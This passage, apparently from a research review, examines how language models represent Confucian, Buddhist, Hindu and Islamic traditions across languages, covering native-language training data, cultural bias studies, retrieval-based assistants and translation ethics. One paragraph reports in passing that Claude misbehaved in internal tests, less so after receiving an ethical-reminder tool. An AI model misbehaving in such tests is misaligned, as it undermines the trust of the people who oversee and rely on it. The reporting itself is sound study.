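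Someone who asks in Chinese whether Confucianism is a religion or a philosophy is therefore using two categories that Zhu Xi did not have. Chinese scholars have argued about the question for more than a century, so a model can draw on plenty of Chinese writing about it, but in much of that writing the scholars take the categories for granted.

Some of the Chinese scholarship also has American roots. Hu Shih studied at Columbia University under John Dewey, and in 1919 published one of the first modern histories of Chinese philosophy. Dewey is the pragmatist whose ideas critics see in Ames's reading of Confucius. A model could therefore learn a somewhat Deweyan reading of Confucius from Chinese text as well as from English.

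People in East Asia now use these words in their own ways, so the words' origins don't settle what they mean today. Many Chinese speakers say that Confucianism is not a *zongjiao*. In Japan, people who visit shrines at New Year and hold Buddhist funerals often tell interviewers that they have no *shūkyō*. This complicates comparisons between models and opinion surveys, because a model that described these people as religious would disagree with the survey but might describe what they do accurately.

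## Does training on more native-language text change how models represent a tradition?

Asking a question in another language can only bring out what a model has already learned. A developer can also train the model on more text in Chinese, Hindi or Arabic, but that text can be of very different kinds. English training examples translated into Chinese don't add any Chinese writer's ideas. Newspapers, novels and forum posts first written in Chinese are native-language text, and could teach a model how people in China talk about Confucius today. The Analects with He Yan's and Zhu Xi's commentaries could teach it how scholars interpreted *ke ji* before anyone translated the phrase into English.

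Hardly any studies have tested the effect of commentaries. Most studies deal with everyday values, foods and names, so their results apply only indirectly to religious and philosophical traditions.

### Better Dutch without more Dutch opinions

Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, examined whether models that are better at a language also more accurately reflect what its speakers think. They told three of Google's Gemma models and three OpenAI models to imagine surveying people on topics from the World Values Survey. The instructions were in English, Danish, Dutch or Portuguese and named no country. GPT-3.5 labelled each imaginary answer as for or against, and the researchers compared the proportions with real survey results.

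Among the Gemma models, better language skills correlated with a closer match in all four languages. Among OpenAI's models, they correlated with a closer match in English and a worse one in Dutch, with no clear correlation in Danish or Portuguese. How consistently a model answered a repeated question predicted the match better than its language skills did.

With only three models from each company, one unusual model could change the pattern. The countries' real survey results were also very similar, with most correlations between 0.7 and 0.95, so a specifically Danish or Dutch outlook is hard to detect. Differences between Thai and American opinion might be easier to find.

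*MSQA* (2026) tested 21 models on 1,064 questions from native sources in 11 language groups. It found that models with good general performance in many languages could still have much weaker knowledge of local culture. Letting the models look things up helped only a little with obscure facts.

### Six models built for India

Several companies and universities have built models for Indian users. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) compared six of these with six global models. When the prompt mentioned no country, all six Indian models were farther from India on Inglehart and Welzel's map of values than the United States was.

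The researchers also used 94 survey questions on which Indian and American opinion differ, and no model's answers leaned significantly towards Indian opinion. On one question, about 53% of Indians said military rule would be a somewhat or very good way to govern, while Sarvam-M, an Indian model, gave "very bad" a probability of 98%. Many Indian developers would probably be happy with that answer, so a poor match with public opinion isn't always a fault.

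A lack of knowledge is harder to defend. Four of the Indian models are retrained versions of global ones, so they can be compared with the originals on 46 multiple-choice questions about Indian culture.

| Global model | Indian version | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Gajendra | 57% | 45% |
| Llama 2 7B | Airavata | 57% | 52% |
| Gemma 7B | Aryabhatta | 50% | 53% |
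| Mistral 3.1 24B | Sarvam-M | 81% | 79% |

A change of two or three points is about one question out of 46, so the last two rows show little change. But Sarvam-M did much worse than Mistral on 29 questions about Indian etiquette, scoring 35% compared with Mistral's 61%. In one question that only Mistral answered correctly, a guest in India passes the salt with only her left hand, which many Indians would find disrespectful.

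The training data is a likely explanation. Airavata, Gajendra and other models were trained partly on questions and answers that English speakers had written and developers had machine-translated into Hindi or other Indian languages. These models are good evidence that adding a language isn't enough, but they show little about the effect of native text. Krutrim, which an Indian company apparently pretrained from scratch, also leaned towards the United States, but neither fact shows how much of its training text Indians wrote.

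Agarwal and colleagues also had 115 Indians write short essays, most of them with suggestions from a model. When the subject was a favourite food or public figure, 92% of Sarvam-M's first suggestions were not Indian. For someone writing about India's Independence Day, it suggested a barbecue. When the researchers told it that the writer was Indian, all of its first suggestions were Indian, but it still described food as a tourist brochure would, with phrases like "spices that tell a story".

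### Arabic writing about the West

Native-language text can also be about other cultures. The Arabic gap-filling test mentioned earlier comes from *Having Beer after Prayer?* (Naous, Ryan and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the CAMeL dataset. For each sentence, the test pairs every Arab candidate with every Western one and counts how often the model gives the Western one a higher probability. Fifty candidates of each kind give 2,500 comparisons. In sentences that only an Arab name or dish would suit, the Western choice should almost never win, but it won between about 40% and 65% of the time.

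Models trained only on Arabic also leaned Western, though usually less than multilingual ones. To find out why, the researchers built a simple model from each of six collections of Arabic text that predicts words by counting sequences of up to four words. The model built from Arabic Wikipedia leaned Western the most, followed by those built from international news and a general web crawl. The models built from local news and tweets leaned Western the least.

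Much of Arabic Wikipedia covers Western subjects, and an Arabic speaker's article about a French football club is still native-language text. Some of the web crawl may also be machine-translated from English. A developer who adds Arabic text without checking its subject matter could therefore strengthen the Western lean. However, CAMeL doesn't test doctrine, and Arabic Wikipedia might be a good source on Islamic law.

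More text may not help if the difficulty lies in the language itself. A follow-up by Naous and Xu, *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (2025), tested models on the same sentences in English and Arabic. The models usually adapted better to Arab culture in English. One reason is that many Arabic names are also ordinary words. The name of the dish *makloube* also means "flipped", while "lasagna" refers only to the dish. Models did worse on Arab items whose names appeared more than a million times in a large web corpus, and many of those names had several senses.

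Classical terms might cause the same problem. *Dao*, the "way" of Daoism, is also an everyday Chinese word for a road, and the character for *ren* also means the kernel of a nut. If a developer collects more sentences containing these characters, most of them might have nothing to do with philosophy.

Other results suggest that the amount of relevant text does matter. *Camellia* (Naous, Savit and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to nine Asian languages and four open models. Western choices typically won 30% to 40% of the comparisons. Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, did best in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Qwen's training data is secret, but models generally did better in a language when their token vocabulary included more of its script, which suggests that they had trained on more text in that language.

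In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) used an OLMo model, so they could check its training data directly. They had it write about the food and clothing of 110 cultures. The model mentioned more distinctive items for cultures that appeared often in the training data, and none for some rare ones. OLMo's data is mainly English, though, so text about a culture can help even when it is in another language.

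### A model from Abu Dhabi

The Orientalism scores mentioned earlier, 1.73 for GPT-4 and 2.18 for Falcon3-7B from Abu Dhabi, seem to be evidence against building models regionally. Shahid used the same questions to start 140 conversations with each model, and Falcon scored worse in 104 of them. The biggest gap was in how passive the models made people in the Middle East appear, with Falcon scoring 2.48 and GPT-4 scoring 1.52.

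But GPT-4 is far larger than Falcon. Small models tend to write in generalities wherever their developers are based, and the scoring scale penalises this. Shahid acknowledges the problem and proposes running the same test on a Western model of Falcon's size, such as Llama 3 8B. If Llama also scored about 2.2, size would explain the difference.

The scoring is also weak, because Claude did it without an independent human check. Shahid revised Claude's instructions on 20 trial conversations until its scores roughly matched Shahid's own. All the conversations were in English, so the test could have missed a benefit that appears only in Arabic. Falcon was also a poor choice for testing the effect of native-language text, because Shahid describes it as mainly an English model.

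Shahid puts more trust in the high scores that both models got for treating Western concepts as neutral, because the models' difference in size can't explain them. Those scores could come from training data the two models share, or from Claude giving a high score to almost any English answer about politics.

In 88% of GPT-4's conversations, Claude found that the model gave a disclaimer about the region's diversity and then ignored it. A model trained on new text could similarly learn to add "commentators disagree" and still explain only one reading, which could mislead anyone testing whether the text had helped.

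### Chinese models and Chinese norms

Some evidence from China suggests the opposite. Baidu's ERNIE was trained on comparable amounts of general web text and Chinese text. *Testing and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that ERNIE scored 7.6 for fitting Chinese culture when asked questions in Chinese about concrete cultural items, while GPT-4 scored 1.8.

*The Cultural Gene of Large Language Models* (Fenech-Borg, Lekovic-Bojovic and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar contrast in values. Its 200 questions included whether an employee should put a groundbreaking personal project before helping the team meet a deadline. GPT-4's answers were strongly individualist and ERNIE's were collectivist, each close to the norms of the model's own country. However, the methods section identifies the Chinese model only as a leading one, "e.g." ERNIE or a model from Alibaba. The researchers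 also asked each model each question only once, with settings that make answers vary.

Even if the contrast is real, Chinese text may not be the cause. ERNIE and GPT-4 also had different post-training, and since 2023 Chinese regulations have required public chatbots to uphold official values. The surveys described earlier, in which Chinese models often gave Western-leaning answers, make it less likely that Chinese text alone produced the contrast.

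A developer can also change a model's choices without giving it any new text. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Values, Different Languages?*, did this with twelve "Chinese Social Values", including harmony, patriotism and integrity. They had a DeepSeek model write thousands of dilemmas with two options, one that upholds a value and one that sacrifices it, and students removed the poor ones. For each layer of the model they wanted to steer, the researchers averaged the internal numbers that the two kinds of option produced, giving *μ*₊ and *μ*₋, and calculated the direction from one average to the other:

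*v* = (*μ*₊ − *μ*₋) / |*μ*₊ − *μ*₋|

When the model later processed a relevant question, they added a multiple of this direction to its internal numbers *h* in the layers where the averages differed most:

new *h* = *h* + *αv*

The number *α* sets the strength of the push. In Chinese, the push raised a Mistral model's agreement score from 63.6 to 83.4. Directions calculated from Chinese text also worked in the other five languages tested.

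But most of the models had little to correct. Before steering, a Llama model trained mainly on English scored 87.5 in Chinese, close to the 89.0 scored by Alibaba's Qwen3. The dilemmas may be too easy, since they set virtues such as integrity against short-term or selfish gain, and a polite chatbot from any country will usually choose integrity. Steering might also make a model favour harmony, but it can't supply knowledge, such as what Kong Anguo wrote about *ke*.

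### A model for Buddhist texts

A model for translating and searching Buddhist literature comes closest to being trained on a tradition's own sources. In *MITRA*, Nehrdich and Keutzer (2026) continued pretraining a Gemma model with nine billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers) on 4.4 billion tokens.

| Training material | Share |
|---|---|
| English scholarship and translations | 40% |
| Sanskrit and Pali texts | 20% |
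| Matching sentences in two languages | 20% |
| Buddhist texts in Chinese | 15% |
| Tibetan texts | 5% |

English thus made up the largest share of the training data, at nearly 1.8 billion tokens, twice as much as Sanskrit and Pali together. That makes sense for a model that translates into English, but it means the model learned modern scholars' interpretations along with the originals. Nehrdich and Keutzer then trained it to translate using about 41,000 examples produced with Claude, because training on human translations had led to repetitive nonsense. Its English may therefore reflect Claude's habits.

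The finished model translated all four languages into English better than a newer Gemma model three times its size, according to scores from Google's Gemini. It did worst in Pali, where the test relied heavily on commentaries. Nehrdich and Keutzer think the model struggled because hardly any of these commentaries exist in English. If they are right, a model may need translations or explanations of a commentary before it can make good use of the original.

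The tests covered translation and search, including whether the model could find the commentary on a given verse. They didn't cover how the model explains *nibbāna*, or whether its explanation differs from the original Gemma's. Anyone could test this, because both models are free to download, but a difference would be hard to interpret because it could come from the Pali or from the English scholarship.

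### What native sources bring with them

Xu and colleagues describe their twelve values as traditional virtues, but they are the "core socialist values" that the Chinese Communist Party has promoted since 2012. They include democracy and the rule of law, which are not ancient Chinese terms. The dilemmas are based on reports in the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper. A model steered this way would learn a government's account of Chinese tradition, much as students under the empire learned Zhu Xi's account for the civil service examinations.

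The party's account has also changed. In August 1973 the *People's Daily* published an article by the philosopher Yang Rongguo that called Confucius a stubborn defender of slavery. In the campaign that followed, newspapers attacked *ke ji fu li*, the phrase from Analects 12.1, as a plan to restore a slave-owning society. Missionaries had no part in that reading, although its stages of history come from Marx. At the same time, the Nationalist government in Taiwan was promoting Confucius for its own political reasons.

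A corpus of "Chinese" text can easily favour either mainland China or Taiwan. Lyu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Bias*, gave 11 models definitions of 110 things that have different names in the two places. Ten of the models, including one built for Taiwan, were more accurate in the mainland's simplified characters than in Taiwan's traditional ones. Asked in simplified characters to name a spiky yellow fruit, an older Qwen model correctly answered "pineapple", but in traditional characters it answered "papaya". The researchers found signs that some Taiwanese terms were rare in the training data. However, most of the models favoured Taiwanese names when choosing whom to hire, so they don't favour the mainland in every kind of answer.

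Native-language commentaries can be just as partisan as translations. The Chandogya Upanishad contains the words *tat tvam asi*, usually translated "you are that". Shankara understood them to mean that a person's true self is identical with ultimate reality. Madhva, a thirteenth-century philosopher who worshipped Vishnu, believed the two are different. Because Sanskrit runs words together, he could divide the same syllables to get *atat tvam asi*, "you are not that". A model trained on only one school's commentaries could present its doctrine as the plain meaning of the Sanskrit.

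Modern reformers have written a great deal in their own languages too. In the early twentieth century the Chinese monk Taixu urged Buddhists to spend less effort on rites for the dead and more on helping the living. Large Buddhist organisations in Taiwan follow this approach and publish widely in Chinese. Adding their books and websites to the training data could reinforce the modern picture of Buddhism that a model has already learned from English text.

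A model trained on more native-language sources will therefore still learn a tradition through someone's interpretation. But these sources could give it more interpretations to report, as long as they include rival schools and the model learns who holds each interpretation.

### The same model with and without the commentaries

Only a controlled experiment can show whether commentaries would have this effect. Researchers could start from an open model such as OLMo and search its training data for commentaries it already contains. They would continue training several copies on equal amounts of different text:

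- Chinese histories and poetry that don't discuss the Analects
- modern Chinese writing about Confucius
- the Analects with its commentaries, from He Yan's edition to Zhu Xi and his later critics
- an English translation of the same commentaries

The histories and poetry are a control, because any classical Chinese might make a model better at reading the Analects. The English translation would show whether the language of a commentary matters or only its content. All the copies would need the same post-training. The researchers would also have to repeat the process a few times, since two training runs on the same text can produce slightly different models.

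They would then ask every copy, in English and in Chinese, about perhaps fifty passages on which commentators disagree. The training text would leave out the commentary on half of these, to test whether a model applies what it has learned to new passages. Readers of classical Chinese who didn't know which copy had written each answer would record which interpretations the answer gave, whether it named the commentators, and whether its explanation actually used the disagreement.

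If only the copies trained on commentaries produced explanations that *ke* might mean "be able to" as well as "subdue", that would be strong evidence that commentaries change how a model represents the Analects. If the copy trained on the Chinese commentaries gave both meanings only in Chinese, the knowledge would not have transferred to English, and English speakers would gain little. If every copy gave one reading by default but listed both when asked for alternatives, the model would already have learned about the disagreement, and training on more text would be the wrong remedy.

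The main practical difficulty is the small amount of text. The Analects has only about 16,000 characters, and a dozen long commentaries might come to a few million, which is very little compared with the 4.4 billion tokens that Nehrdich and Keutzer used. Researchers could repeat the commentaries many times, but the model might then memorize them and recite Zhu Xi without applying his ideas elsewhere. Including commentaries on all the Confucian classics would reduce this risk. Nehrdich and Keutzer trained their model in four weeks on eight graphics processors, so a university could run a similar experiment.

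A Buddhist version could compare copies of one model trained with and without the Pali commentaries. The passages that Metzger and Phophichit collected would suit it well because they come with three human translations. The most informative would be those where an old commentary supports a reading that Bodhi, Sujato and Ṭhānissaro all reject. If only the copy trained on the commentaries offered that reading, it could not have got the reading from any of the three translators.

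## What could developers, translators and users do, and at what cost?

Nehrdich and Keutzer's model took four weeks to train. Changing how an existing model answers is much quicker, and users can do some of it themselves by asking for more than one translation.

### One word or a paragraph

Suppose someone asks a chatbot what *dukkha* means in Buddhism. A short answer would be: "*Dukkha* means suffering. The Buddha taught that life is full of it and that it ends when craving ends." A longer answer could show the translators and their disagreement:

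> *Dukkha* is the Pali word for what is wrong with ordinary life. Bodhi and Sujato translate it as "suffering", Ṭhānissaro as "stress", and some other writers as "unsatisfactoriness". Buddhist texts apply it to pain, to pleasant things because they don't last, and to everything that depends on conditions. "Suffering" suits a toothache but seems odd for a good meal. "Stress" suits the meal better but sounds too mild for a death in the family. "Unsatisfactoriness" covers all these uses, but hardly anyone uses the word in speech.

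The longer answer explains why a Buddhist text might call a good meal *dukkha*, which would be baffling if the word meant only suffering. But it is four and a half times as long, and each added statement could be wrong. If a model got each statement right 95% of the time, independently of the others, an answer with two statements would be entirely correct 90% of the time, and one with eight only 66%. Few readers would notice if the model credited "stress" to the wrong translator.

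For most people, including someone who has just lost a parent, a compromise would probably be enough. The model could answer "suffering", add a sentence about pleasant things that don't last, and name the translators if asked. A student comparing translations needs the full answer.

Showing whole passages side by side gives readers more to judge by and can expose a machine's mistakes. The major errors that Metzger and colleagues found in models' Pali translations included omissions, invented additions, lost negatives and confusion over who did what. A reader who knows no Pali could spot many of these by comparing the machine's version with three human translations, which seldom differ on such points. Errors in doctrinal terms, also common, are harder to spot because the human translators disagree about those terms.

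The reader has three times as much to read, and the developer needs translations it is allowed to reprint. Metzger and colleagues began with 380 texts that all three translators had put online on suitable terms. These included only 39 of the 152 discourses in the *Majjhima Nikāya*, one of the main Pali collections.

Leaving *dukkha* in Pali with a short gloss takes less space, and is a brief form of Appiah's thick translation. But untranslated words pick up English meanings. Many English speakers, for example, now use "karma" for someone getting what they deserve. *Dharma* can mean a person's duty in the Gita and the Buddha's teaching in a Buddhist text, so leaving it untranslated in both could make two ideas look like one. The gloss therefore has to change with the text, and whoever writes it still has to interpret the word. Translators at 84000 may use AI to draft definitions of terms,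 but a qualified person has to review them.

### Looking up the source

A model that answers from memory can invent a quotation. In retrieval-augmented generation, software first searches a chosen collection and gives the model the passages it finds. *Ansari* (Kadous, Elsayed and colleagues, 2026) describes an Islamic assistant that works this way and has handled more than 140,000 conversations. Its model can search the Quran, hadith (reports of what Muhammad said and did), an encyclopedia of Islamic law, and commentary on the Quran. It can search up to ten times before it must answer. Its instructions forbid it to cite a hadith it hasn't retrieved or to attribute a ruling to a scholar without a reference.

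Retrieval can make a weak model much more accurate. In *From RAG to Agentic RAG for Faithful Islamic Question Answering*, Bhatia, Mubarak and colleagues (2026) tested a small Qwen model that answered about 22% of questions correctly on its own. Its accuracy rose to 39% when software supplied Quran verses, and to 49% when the model could search repeatedly. But the test used only questions with a single correct answer, so it doesn't show whether retrieval helps a model explain a disagreement.

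Stronger models gain less from retrieval. *IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions from seven schools of Islamic law. GPT-5 answered 67.7% correctly without retrieval, and Ansari later scored 64.5% on the same test. Ansari challenged false assumptions in questions more often, 96% of the time compared with 82% for GPT-5.

An Ansari conversation typically uses about 100,000 tokens and costs roughly ten cents. If each of ChatGPT's 70 million weekly requests about religion cost that much, OpenAI would spend $7 million a week on them. This estimate is probably too high, because one conversation can include several requests and OpenAI runs its own models. Kadous and colleagues acknowledge that citing sources makes the answers longer and slower.

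A model with access to commentaries may not use them. Ansari searched the Quran in 52% of a sample of 22,081 conversations but the commentary in only 3%. Its Quran search also returns an English translation with the Arabic, so the results can include a translator's framing. A developer who wants named commentaries in the answers may have to require the model to search them.

### Asking for a named school

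Sunni Islam has four main schools of law, which regard one another as legitimate. *IslamicMMLU* (2026) measures whether a model favours one of them, using 800 questions on which the schools differ. An impartial model would choose each school's position about 25% of the time. Ansari leaned towards the Shafi'i school, although it is instructed not to take sides. A user who follows the Maliki school could therefore unknowingly adopt a rule that their school rejects.

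The user can avoid this by naming a school. *Sacred or Synthetic?* includes the question of whether to hold a funeral prayer for someone whose body is elsewhere. The founders of the Shafi'i and Hanbali schools accepted the practice because Muhammad once prayed this way for the Najashi, the ruler of Aksum in East Africa. The founders of the Maliki and Hanafi schools held that only Muhammad was permitted to do so. If the user names a school, the model can give one short answer without presenting it as the view of all Muslims.

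However, the model has to get the school's position right. In the study by Elmahjub and colleagues, GPT-4o got 56% of Hanafi rulings right but only 37% of Maliki ones. The researchers also told models to say "I don't know" if they had the slightest doubt, or they would go to jail. A Gemini model then got only 1% wrong, but it was not much use because it declined to answer 90%.

These models are now old, but Elmahjub and colleagues found that adding worked examples to the prompt improved only two of nine models by more than one percentage point, and concluded that prompting can't replace missing knowledge. Naming a school should work better when the model can also look up that school's books.

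### Labelling the training text

A developer could put a label before each training text, such as "Translated by James Legge, missionary, 1861, for European readers". Nobody seems to have tried this with translations of scripture, but researchers have tested a simpler label, the document's web address. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) put the address before each document, then left it out for the last 10% of training so that the model would also work without it. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that this method made pretraining 33% faster. Adding an address to a prompt could also steer the finished model's answers.

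The main benefit came from grouping documents by source, which scrambled addresses also did. A model might therefore learn which texts are Legge's without learning how his being a missionary affected them.

Labelling training text can also make models worse at inferring the kind of text from a short passage, as *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found in experiments with artificial languages. "What is *dukkha*?" is a very short prompt, so labelling might not improve the default answer that most people get.

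Someone also has to produce accurate labels. The Buddhist Digital Resource Center (BDRC) is cataloguing individual Tibetan works as it prepares millions of pages for AI training. English web pages are harder to label because some adapt a translator's wording. In *2025 lucid24.org sutta translations getting an update* (2025), a blogger who adapts Sujato's translations wants to use scripts to replace "mendicant" with "monk" and "immersion" with "undistractible-lucidity". Labelling the adapted text "Sujato" would credit Sujato with wording he rejected.

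### Consulting religious groups

Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI*, a post from May 2026, describes the company's meetings with people from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, including clergy and academics. Anthropic wanted to learn how good character forms, and hopes the meetings will inform Claude's constitution, the document that sets out the model's values. It says it isn't trying to align Claude with any one tradition.

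*To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion* (Fauria, 2026) reports an objection from Webb Keane, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan. Keane argues that treating religion as a source of moral principles anyone can extract already favours some traditions and distorts others. The idea of religion as a rule book comes from religions of scripture, in practice the Abrahamic ones (Judaism, Christianity and Islam). A tradition that consists mainly of rites, or of obligations to particular people and gods, would have less to offer a project that extracts principles. Müller's *Sacred Books of the East* had a similar bias because it represented each religion by its texts.

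Fauria also quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman, who said that ChatGPT should reflect something like a "weighted average" of humanity's moral views. It is hard to see how this would work for the funeral prayer, where two schools say yes and two say no, because any average would be a position that none of the four holds.

People who attended Anthropic's meetings were more favourable. Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher of religion at the University of Notre Dame, was impressed by how rigorously the company engaged with religion, and called the meetings "pretty nerdy", in a good way. Brian Patrick Green, a technology ethicist, says in Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI* that the company seemed sincere. But he recalls that participants weren't sure what would happen to the information they had given.

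Sullivan and Green are good witnesses to how the company behaved, but Keane's objection would hold even if everyone was sincere. Sullivan's meeting brought together Christians of different denominations, who were perhaps less likely to raise that objection. A late April meeting included Jewish, Hindu and Sikh participants, among others.

One of Anthropic's experiments partly addresses Keane's complaint, because it came from a discussion of relationships in which scholars of neuroscience and character formation talked about how a mentor can act as an external conscience. Anthropic then gave Claude a tool it could use during a task to remind itself of its ethical commitments. Claude misbehaved markedly less in several internal tests, although Anthropic doesn't yet know how much of this came from the reminder and how much from pausing. The tool also replaced the mentor with a short text, which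 is closer to the rule book that Keane complains about.

These meetings were about Claude's character, and wouldn't necessarily change how it explains *dukkha*. Asking Buddhists to review Claude's explanations would be more direct. Lai, in *AI Ethics and the Humanities*, describes plans for monks from Bhutan's Central Monastic Body to monitor a chatbot called BuddhaBot Plus before its public release. Such a review takes time, and it gives one institution the power to decide what counts as correct Buddhism.

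### Whose permission?

According to the Oxford Pali Translation Project, Sujato set out to translate the Pali discourses after failing to obtain copyright-free translations for SuttaCentral. He criticizes AI, and in *here's a picture i drew* he compares it to the counterfeit teaching that the Buddha warned would make the true one disappear. According to a forum post in *Anything to say about AI*, a separate app that reads SuttaCentral's texts aloud moved to its own web address to respect his wish for an AI-free site. AI companies have no legal duty to respect that wish, because he dedicated the translations to the public domain.

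A company could still choose to ask living translators for permission and leave out those who refuse. This would be considerate, but it might make the framing problem worse. The older translations by Legge and Rhys Davids would remain, and their share of the training text would grow with each modern translator who withdrew. Paying for permission might persuade some translators to stay, though probably not those who object on religious grounds.

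Religious communities also disagree among themselves. BDRC is releasing its Tibetan texts into the public domain because it wants AI companies to train on them. *Magic or Mayhem*, an essay on translating Tibetan texts, says that most tantric works require an oral transmission, an empowerment and a teacher's explanation before anyone may legitimately translate them. That rule applies regardless of a text's copyright status. A catalogue could mark such works as restricted, but a developer would have to decide whether to respect the mark.

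### When machine translations become training data

The translation project 84000 has published English versions of about 70% of the Kangyur, the Tibetan collection of the Buddha's words, but very little of the even larger Tengyur, which contains the treatises. Models could translate the rest much faster than people can. Dhamma.gift's *Translating the Āgamas* introduces a MITRA model for translating these Chinese collections, which correspond to the Pali discourses. If people post machine translations online, later models may train on them. When no human has translated a text, the only English version could be a machine translation that contains errors.

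Repeated training on machine output could also remove minority wordings. In the earlier invented example, a model running at a temperature of 0.5 raised "monks" from 70% of the corpus to 91% of its output and cut "mendicants" from 10% to 2%. If a second model trained only on that output and ran at the same temperature, it would write "monks" 99.3% of the time and "mendicants" about once in 2,400. In practice, later models would also train on human translations, which would slow this down, except for texts that have no human translation.

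84000 has decided not to use AI for first drafts of canonical texts it intends to publish. When its translators use AI for other tasks, they must record the prompt, the model and the date. In its policy paper, 84000 also warns that polished machine translations could overshadow slower, more careful work. With this caution, many texts will remain unavailable to English readers for years. In Tricycle, Donald Lopez asks whether every Buddhist text needs translating at all, now that AI has made it seem possible.

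Anyone who publishes a machine translation could print the source text beside it and label it with the name of the model that produced it. Developers could then leave the translation out of their training data, or give it less weight than a human one. This depends on people keeping the label when they copy the text, and several publishers dropped even Legge's notes when they reprinted his translation of the Analects.
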